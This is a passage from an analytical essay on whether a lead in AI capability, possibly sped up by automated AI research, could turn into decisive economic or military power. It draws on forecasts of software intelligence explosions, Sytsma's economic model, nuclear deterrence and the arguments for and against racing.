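Larger leads shrink faster than this, because the follower has more to copy relative to its own speed. If d is 1, a six-month lead would fall to about 1.5 months, not the 2.2 months the table implies.

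Automation therefore increases the amount of progress in each month of a lead without making the lead last longer. If research runs ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. Whether this saves Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on whether a decisive advantage comes from a lead in time or a lead in ideas. When a commenter suggested that it was the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo replied that this would probably make a better model than his own. He still thought a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in the past, mainly because leaks and spying wouldn't keep up with research.

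### When the follower is not the leader's equal

That result assumes the follower would move as fast as the leader did at the same level of capability. Real followers have fewer chips, so their research is slower. In the earlier example, the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, the follower's research adds 8, and copying keeps the gap at 6 points. How automation would affect that gap depends on what it speeds up.

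| What becomes ten times as fast | Steady gap (points) | Steady lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 months |
| Both sides' research | 60 | 5 months |
| Only the leader's research | 132 | 11 months |
| Both sides' research, and copying | 6 | About two weeks |

The third case could arise if the follower had no spare chips to run automated researchers. Even then, the lead in months only about doubles, because such a large gap gives the follower a lot to copy. This estimate is generous to the follower, since it requires the follower to absorb well over 100 points of someone else's progress every year.

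The last case matters because AI might speed up copying too. A follower could use its own AI systems to study a leader's papers, product behavior and stolen code, and so learn much faster from each leak even if leaks became no more common. But if the leader's secrecy halves the diffusion rate while both sides' research runs ten times as fast, the gap grows to 120 points and the lead to ten months.

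These steady gaps take a year or more to develop, and a very fast burst of progress could be over before then. In a short burst, the initial lead and any delay before the follower automates matter most. Suppose research becomes ten times as fast once a model passes some threshold, and the follower gets there six months after the leader. In those six months, the leader makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the follower then needs another three months to free up chips and reorganize its research, the leader makes seven and a half years' worth.

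### How fast a software intelligence explosion might be

These examples assume ten times the old pace. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the real figure. They start on the day a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on they hold the company's chips fixed, so only better software can produce further progress. Better software provides more AI research labor, which produces still better software.

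Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. They assume that this has recently happened every three months. After automation, each doubling takes longer or shorter than the one before, by a factor of

2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>.

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The other number, p, measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible.

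| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labor (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The value of r determines whether there is an explosion, and there is little evidence for what that value is. Davidson and Houlden started with a measurement for image-recognition software, where r was about 1.4. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger scales of hardware. A final cut, because ideas get harder to find, left 1.2. Another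 cut of the same size would put r below 1.

They then drew thousands of random combinations of the four quantities and calculated how much progress each would give. They measured this as overall AI progress at recent rates, and they attribute half of that progress to better software and half to more compute.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits within a year | Chance that it fits within four months |
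|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Many current leads are about four months long, so the last column is the most relevant to winner-takes-all arguments. If Davidson and Houlden are right, a company that fully automates research four months before its rivals has roughly a 40% chance of making at least three years of progress in those four months. These chances apply only once AI can do all of the research, and only if nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

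The estimates give much less support to the upper half of Kokotajlo's range. Davidson and Houlden think progress averaged over a year could be more than ten times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. A six-month lead would then amount to much less than his 30 years.

Their formula can also show what happens to a lead between two developers. Suppose they have the same chips, one is six months behind, and nothing diffuses. With the median values, their software improves like this:

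| Months after the leader automates | Leader's doublings since automating | Follower's doublings since automating | Gap, in software progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Not yet automated | 6 months |
| 6 | 17 | 0 | 4.3 years |
| 12 | 26 | 17 | 2.2 years |
| 18 | 29 | 26 | 10 months |

The follower is six months behind throughout. The gap in capability grows more than eightfold in the first half-year and then mostly closes over the following year, because the leader runs short of improvements while the follower is still making the easier ones. When the gap is widest, the leader's software advantage is equivalent to running more than 100,000 times as many copies of the follower's AI.

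Most of that gap comes from the initial jump. With the median values, software progress immediately rises to eight times its old pace, peaks at about nine times within three months, and falls below three times by the end of the year. The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion adds very little. With higher values of r, it would add much more, and the gap would be wider and might last longer.

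Other forecasters expect smaller or faster software explosions. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient. A tenfold gain is about a year of progress at recent rates, so a follower that missed the whole explosion would fall only about a year further behind. *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario that Kokotajlo later worked on, has a faster explosion than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. AI researchers "remain divided" on whether such explosions are possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

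### Whether a shortage of chips would hold research back

An AI researcher with a new idea still has to test it, and the tests use chips. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the company suddenly has 900 times as much research labor but no more compute for experiments, so each unit of labor has 1/900 as much compute. Getting more chips would take a long time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, while a company can use better software for research almost immediately.

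Davidson and Houlden allow for part of this problem. In the simplest version of their calculation, labor and compute count equally, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of research by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by another 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Together, 900 times the labor makes research about 15 times as fast.

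The more serious problem is that, in the formula, extra labor can always make up for missing compute. Suppose instead that half the time in every research project is spent waiting for experiments, and that nobody can shorten the wait. Infinitely fast researchers would then only double the pace. Some limit like this must apply at some point, since thinking can't replace every test.

The reply is that better researchers need less compute for each discovery. They can test ideas on smaller models, choose more promising experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. AI researchers surveyed by the *AI 2027* team expected to make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. In a separate survey, five researchers' average estimate implied that full automation would make software progress about ten times as fast. When they estimated each source of speed-up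 separately, the total came to 28 times, which shows how rough such guesses are. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight times because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements before full automation, which would make these estimates too high.

A shortage of chips would make automation less explosive, but it would also favor whoever has the most chips. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would improve its software about a quarter as fast as a leader with equally good software. If the follower couldn't copy anything, it would fall another nine months behind every year. With a diffusion rate of 1 and steady progress, its lag would settle at about nine months. The effect would be much smaller among American companies with similar numbers of chips. Scarce chips are therefore a stronger reason to expect the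 American lead over China to last than to expect one company to leave the rest behind.

### How much AI sped up research in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that this process has begun. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's benchmark gains, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

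METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. This is modest evidence that compute doesn't set a hard limit on progress at twice the old pace, but little evidence about eight times that pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

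In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress takes about ten times the research labor. That would be like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes. Growth in compute contributes some of the progress and hasn't sped up, so for overall progress to have doubled, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiments contribute equally to software progress, labor must have risen by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

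Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In an earlier Anthropic survey, in March, 130 research staff put their output at a median of four times what it would be without AI. Anthropic itself thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticized the survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

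Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code review has become a bottleneck because people still do much of it.

In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while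 the agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people still chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

AI seems to do less well when people have already found most of the easy improvements. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reported that AI agents had so far made only small contributions. The starting code in Anthropic's test leaves much more room for improvement, which helps explain the 52-fold result.

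At twice the old pace, a five-month lead represents as much progress as ten months did before. That is still far from the several years in Kokotajlo's scenario, but the acceleration may continue. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

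### Whether followers have the same tools

A follower that can use equally good AI for its own research speeds up as much as the leader does. Anthropic eventually sells much of what its own researchers use, and OpenAI has comparable models. Rivals like OpenAI are usually only weeks or a few months behind in the AI tools they can use. Chinese developers can use Kimi K3 and other open-weight models, which trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, or get access to American models through resellers.

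A few months make a large difference to how much research AI can do. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic also examined cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had a separate Claude judge whether Anthropic's models would have chosen a better next step. Its best model from November 2025 did so 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, 64%. When the researcher's choice was good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A follower using tools from half a year earlier would have had a much weaker research assistant. This is the situation the equations describe, in which the follower speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

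The number of copies a company can run also matters. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. This is a loose comparison with ordinary users, who have far less compute than a large Chinese developer. Still, anyone who downloads open weights needs the chips to run thousands of automated researchers. Nobody seems to have published an estimate like METR's for a Chinese company, so it is unclear how much AI has sped up research at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

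A leader can influence whether automated research widens its lead by choosing whether to sell its best research model. If it offers the model to everyone, its followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is six points behind and both sides use the model to progress at 140 points a year. The gap stays at six points, which is now only about two weeks of progress. If the leader instead keeps the model to itself for six months while working at that pace, it advances 70 points before the follower can start using the model.

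## Whether a capability lead becomes lasting power

A country with the best AI in the world doesn't become richer or better armed until it uses that AI to build factories, weapons or businesses, and it has to finish before its rivals catch up or intervene. How much a lead is worth depends on how long this takes.

Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon, and the leader needs C months to build enough of them. A follower gets equally good AI L months later and needs C′ months to build its own. The leader then has the weapon to itself for

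L + C′ − C months.

If the follower is five months behind and both sides need two years to build a weapon, the leader's monopoly on it lasts five months. The slow construction gives the follower two years of warning, but it doesn't shorten the monopoly if both sides are equally slow. If the follower can build the weapon in 19 months, the leader gets no monopoly. The follower may also be able to use a cheap countermeasure instead of building the weapon.

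A lead could still last without any use of force if early gains paid for further gains, so that the gap kept growing.

### How an economic lead could feed itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this possibility for two blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one where the leader's gains keep widening its lead until the follower can't realistically restore the balance. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a much richer country can't necessarily dictate to a poorer one.

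The model follows four gaps between the blocs:

- technology (x), or how productive each side's AI is
- deployment (z), or how widely each economy uses it
- hardware (h), meaning chips, data centers and energy
- capital (k), meaning all other equipment and buildings

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The income gap is

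y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z).

The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that fades, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

technology: λ<sub>x</sub>x + βz

deployment: ρx + λ<sub>z</sub>z

hardware: μy + λ<sub>h</sub>h

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years as the follower copies the leader. A positive λ<sub>x</sub> means better AI speeds up AI research by more than diffusion can offset, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other parameters describe how one gap affects another. Wider use of AI yields experience that improves it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income buys more hardware (μ).

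A short calculation shows when the gap closes. For a given technology gap x, deployment settles at about ρx/|λ<sub>z</sub>|. That much extra deployment adds βρx/|λ<sub>z</sub>| a year to the technology gap, while diffusion removes |λ<sub>x</sub>|x. If λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are both negative, the gap therefore closes when

λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> > βρ

and widens when βρ is larger. Suppose both gaps would shrink by themselves at 0.2 a year, so that the left side is 0.04. If β and ρ are 0.1 each, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are 0.9 each, the product is 0.81 and the leader pulls away. Sytsma calls this route to dominance the development flywheel.

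Hardware shortages change the result, because a leader can't deploy AI that it has no chips to run. Its income then has to pay for hardware before deployment can grow. If capital adjusts quickly, the gap widens when

βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ).

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, β is 0.2, μ is 0.05 and gaps shrink at 0.15 a year. The left side is then 0.010 and the right side 0.015, so the gap closes, but it would take about 30 years to halve. A follower would see little practical difference between catching up this slowly and staying behind permanently.

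Capital can either adjust almost immediately to differences in productivity or build up gradually through saving. When hardware is plentiful, a gradual buildup delays the income gap but doesn't affect whether the gap eventually closes.

### Why half the simulated leads became dominance

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Sytsma counted the outcome as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

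| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20% | 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 21% | 20% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 22% | 20% |

About half of all runs reached a 100-fold gap, and about a fifth converged. In the rest, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's.

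Making the head start eight times as long raised the share of extreme outcomes by 16 to 20 percentage points but hardly changed the share that converged. This is because the equations are linear apart from the hardware limit, so feedback strong enough to widen a large gap will also widen a tiny one. The head start mostly determines how far the leader gets in 20 years.

The gap also grew slowly. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about ten years to reach the 100-fold gap with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. With the fastest explosions, it took three years to reach that gap.

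Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the development flywheel. The flywheel is rare because leaders run short of hardware. Across the ranges Sytsma sampled, roughly six in seven runs without an explosion would have met the flywheel condition if chips had never been scarce.

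The headline figure of one half reflects the sampled ranges more than real-world odds. Sytsma drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, but only 5% or 6% of the others did. If one run in five had included an explosion, the overall share reaching that gap would have been about 20%. Sytsma is right that dominance doesn't require an explosion, but in this model it is unusual without one.

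The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on the assumption that only the leader automates AI research, and the model keeps each λ constant for 20 years. In Sytsma's typical explosion, the gap has to keep widening for a decade, whereas with Davidson and Houlden's median values, a follower with equal chips regained most of the lost ground within 18 months. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer cases would diverge, and in those that did, the gap would level off at a large but finite size.

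Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One package of measures, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without an explosion but only 6% of those with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective. Sytsma doesn't model how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could restrict that rival's chip supply.

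The model makes several other simplifications that affect what the results mean. It assumes that AI can replace human labor in every task, although Sytsma shows that relaxing this assumption doesn't rule out dominance. It also assumes that the AI always does what its operators intend, and that there are no third countries to ally against the leader or supply the follower. Finally, it measures income, which isn't the same as power over others. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

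### Whether the next step in capability can be decisive

There may be no level of AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone one level below, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing assume there is. If AI systems improve in steps, an actor at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 even though no single step between them is decisive. The size of the lead would then matter much more than being first to any particular level.

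*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. But IAPS also expects that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research.

These two positions are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a decisive advantage requires a 60-point lead on the ECI. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the leader would have to be more than four years ahead, but at ten times that pace, about five months would be enough. So the step argument is a good reason to doubt that today's leads are decisive, but it would be a weaker one if research became much faster and rivals couldn't copy the results.

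A side with a small overall lead can also be the only one able to do a particular task. Kimi K3, for example, was only about five months behind on the ECI, but it never completed the full attacks on Chrome that the best American models often did. Such a gap would decide a conflict only if the task mattered enough to settle it and the weaker side had no other defense.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leader benefits from an intelligence explosion only if it keeps control of the resulting AI, and that faster progress makes control harder. This matters for Sytsma's results because 96% of the runs that ended in extreme dominance had an intelligence explosion, and the model assumes that nobody loses control of one.

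### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This four-year monopoly lasted far longer than any recorded lead in AI, and the technology was about as decisive as a weapon can be. Yet during that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States answered the blockade with an airlift. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs.

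This is partly because turning the atomic monopoly into usable military power took nearly as long as the monopoly lasted. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that the United States had fewer than a dozen bomb cores in 1946. By mid-1948 it had about 50. It also needed suitable bombers, trained crews and a plan for using the bombs. Meanwhile, James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, was counting on the monopoly to make up for low military spending, which he called a "calculated risk".

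The United States built most of its numerical lead in nuclear warheads after its monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union had about five. This fits the formula at the start of the section, because the Soviet Union also needed years to go from one successful test to a useful arsenal. In the early 1950s, the United States could have done enormous damage to the Soviet Union with much less fear of retaliation than it had later.

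The United States chose not to use its nuclear monopoly to launch a preemptive attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate such an attack, and that they didn't want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. The monopoly still gave the United States influence over allies and institutions, though that is much less power than control over rivals. *The United States and the Start of the Nuclear Era* describes how nuclear weapons shaped the postwar order that American leaders built.

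The comparison with AI is imperfect, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion. Advanced AI might help to design its successors, run factories and find enemy submarines, none of which a bomb can do. A developer can also copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns, so it wouldn't have to spend years building a stockpile. American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how another government would act, which is what many advocates of racing worry about.

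But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack in 1946. China and Russia both have them now, so an AI leader would face a harder task than President Truman did. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail* has the same weakness, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons either.

### How nuclear weapons protect a follower

A country that falls far behind in AI can still devastate an attacker if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive to strike back. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways the leading country might overcome this threat. It could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles the rival launches in return.

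Submarines make the first strike especially difficult. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the oceans are noisy and getting noisier, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If a leader had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, it would destroy all ten only 60% of the time. To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9% chance for each. It would also have to destroy missile silos and truck-mounted launchers within the same few minutes, and it could never rehearse the attack.

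Command networks also have backups. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed.

A follower doesn't need the best AI to keep this protection. It can add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more missiles. During parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well, but never well enough to be sure of destroying them all, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to make such adjustments, but that automated military research might make it advance too fast. Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that very fast progress could create dangerous periods before a follower has time to respond.

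*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that an AI leader could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. Pimpale thinks earlier attempts failed because of cost and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. The leader could then afford radar satellites that watch all the oceans, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. The follower would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

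Pimpale's arithmetic is less favorable than it looks. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A tenfold saving would only bring the two costs level, and the $100,000 interceptor he then imagines would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Research and administration account for about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI made all of that free, the remaining production costs, which include materials and welding, would still have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale replies that components are expensive mainly because of research and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand.

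Even if he is right, the leader would need years to build and launch everything. The follower would see the satellites going up and could expand its arsenal or try to sabotage the project. Pimpale warns that the follower would have to act early, before the leader's AI was good enough to keep costs falling despite anything the follower did.

Some leaders might be tempted to attack even if they could destroy only 90% of a rival's weapons. Many academics consider such an attack pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. How large a lead a country needs therefore depends partly on how much damage its government would accept, which can't be inferred from any measure of AI capability.

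### Sabotage and coalitions

A follower that expects to lose a contest later has a reason to interfere now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might sabotage the leader's training runs or, in an extreme case, fire missiles at its data centers. They discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which each power holds back because it expects the others to disable any project that gets too close to superintelligence.

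Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a large lead can be more dangerous to its owner than a small one. A rival that thinks it can still win will probably keep competing, but one that knows it is losing, and believes the winner will be able to disarm it, may decide that even a limited war is worth the risk. The leader could avoid this only if its rivals did not know about the project or did not understand what was at stake, and a project that needs enormous data centers is hard to hide. They also think the leader would need a sudden jump in military capability, since a gradual improvement would give others time to respond.

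Sabotage could end an AI lead by delaying the leader temporarily. Most AI leads are shorter than a year, and according to Sytsma's sources, a data center takes 15 months to five and a half years to build. Destroying the site where the leader trains its best model could therefore erase the whole lead, unless the leader had spare capacity elsewhere. The threat weakens if developers spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms let them advance with fewer chips. Sabotage could also lead to nuclear war, so a government might hesitate until it was too late.

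Rivals can also join forces, which Sytsma's two-bloc model can't represent. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and its economy grows 26% a year faster than everyone else's, fast enough to become 100 times the size of an initially equal rival in 20 years. It would overtake any rival of equal size immediately, but it would need almost five years to match the rest of the world combined.

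Pooling research would help the followers too. In the earlier example of Kokotajlo's argument, the rivals would have had 1,460 ideas to the leader's 1,100 if they had shared their discoveries with one another.

Such a coalition might not form. Countries close behind the leader may prefer to buy its AI, and an American lead would start with many of the most important countries on America's side. These include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. If those two turned against a leader, its stock of hardware would stop growing long before its AI stopped improving.

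### How long it takes to build things

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. They quote Cotra, who expects superhuman AI to produce things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that automated research would far surpass human experts, but they don't think it follows that other technologies would arrive just as quickly.

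One proposed method is to choose a technology, state how many AI workers there are and what equipment they can use, and then estimate how long the work would take. Its proponents offer no estimates of their own and know of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labor and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. This shows that physical growth could be very fast once the robots exist, but not how long it would take to get them.

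Other figures give a rough idea of how slow conversion is now, or might be.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Build a data center | 1.25 to 5.5 years | Past projects, in Sytsma |
| Build a chip factory | 2.5 to 6.5 years | Past projects, in Sytsma |
| Smartphone ownership rises from 10% to 50% | 4 years | Past adoption, in Sytsma |
| Build forces that could defeat a nuclear deterrent | Until the mid-2030s | Pimpale's forecast |
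| Reach a 100-fold income gap with an intelligence explosion | About 10 years | Median in Sytsma's model |

All of these are longer than the roughly five-month lead the United States had over China when Kimi K3 came out. AI would shorten some of them, but unevenly. Suppose a weapons project takes four years, half for design and half for construction and testing. If AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the project still takes 2.2 years. Armies also need time to train people, rewrite their plans and learn to trust a new system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that general-purpose technologies rarely lead to military dominance quickly.

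When construction is slow, the country that builds fastest has an advantage, and that may not be the country with the best AI. China has a larger manufacturing base than the United States. If it could build drones in 19 months that took the United States 24, it would cancel out a five-month lead in AI. Sytsma warns that export controls aimed at frontier models may not be enough, because China could gain an advantage by deploying AI and building infrastructure on a larger scale.

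A capability lead turns into power fastest when the leader doesn't have to build anything. A cyberattack needs only a model, the chips that already run it and a way into the target, so a lead of a few months could be enough to carry one out. The attack could temporarily shut down a rival's data centers or power supply. But to keep a nuclear-armed rival from recovering, the leader would have to repeat the attack against improving defenses or follow it with physical force, and the rival would still have its missiles.

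## What short leads imply for racing and for pausing

A country that drops safety rules to move faster accepts a risk that may be permanent in return for a lead that may last only months. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this is a bad trade. Abiri calls the policy "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think that getting ahead even a month sooner does more for a country's security than oversight could.

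Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three claims, but the record of AI leads is mainly evidence about whether a lead lasts.

Abiri's main evidence is that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted almost 12 times as much private investment. Percentage differences in Arena scores are a poor measure, and the gap widened over the following year, from about 24 points to 39. But China's average lag of about seven months supports the same conclusion.

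Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defense. The argument therefore holds only if leads are short and short leads are worth little. The record is good evidence that leads have been short, but much weaker evidence of what a short lead will be worth later.

### When one more month matters

Supporters of racing can reply that close competition makes speed more valuable. When two countries are level, an extra month might decide which of them first builds AI that can do AI research by itself, but it would hardly affect the outcome if one were two years ahead.

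How much the month is worth depends on how long a lead has to be to become decisive. As an illustration, say that the leader's eventual lead is uncertain, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three months, and that hurrying adds one month to it. The chance of a decisive lead then rises by this many percentage points:

| Expected lead before hurrying | If any lead is decisive | If it takes six months | If it takes a year |
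|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2.5 | Almost 0 |
| Five months | 2.5 | 13 | 1.3 |

An extra month of lead helps most when the expected lead is already close to the length needed to be decisive. If any lead at all were decisive, two evenly matched American companies would gain a lot from hurrying. The United States was about five months ahead of China when Kimi K3 came out, so it would gain most if a decisive lead were around six months. If a decisive lead were a year, neither the companies nor the country would gain much. Short leads are therefore an argument against racing only if they aren't decisive, which depends on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly a country can turn it into power.

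### Leads that last only while the leader keeps moving

The recorded leads come from a period in which the leaders were moving as fast as they could. They don't show that a leader could have slowed down and kept the same lead. In Gan's model, a leader is safe from being overtaken indefinitely only if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the earlier example, where the follower's research adds 8 ECI points a year and copying closes the gap at a rate of 1, the leader's speed matters like this:

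| Leader's speed (points a year) | What happens to its lead |
|---|---|
| 14 | Stays at 6 points, or about five months |
| 11 | Shrinks toward 3 points, or about three months |
| 8 | Shrinks toward zero, but the follower never passes |
| 6 | Ends after about 17 months, when the follower passes |

So America's lead over China may have lasted partly because American companies kept racing, which weakens any claim that speed makes no difference. But in the example, advancing at 14 points a year instead of 11 preserves about two extra months of lead, so racing is justified only if those two months are worth the added risk.

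### Whether racing buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner argues that only a large lead leaves time to stop and make AI safe. If he is right, a narrow lead is a reason to speed up.

However, racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

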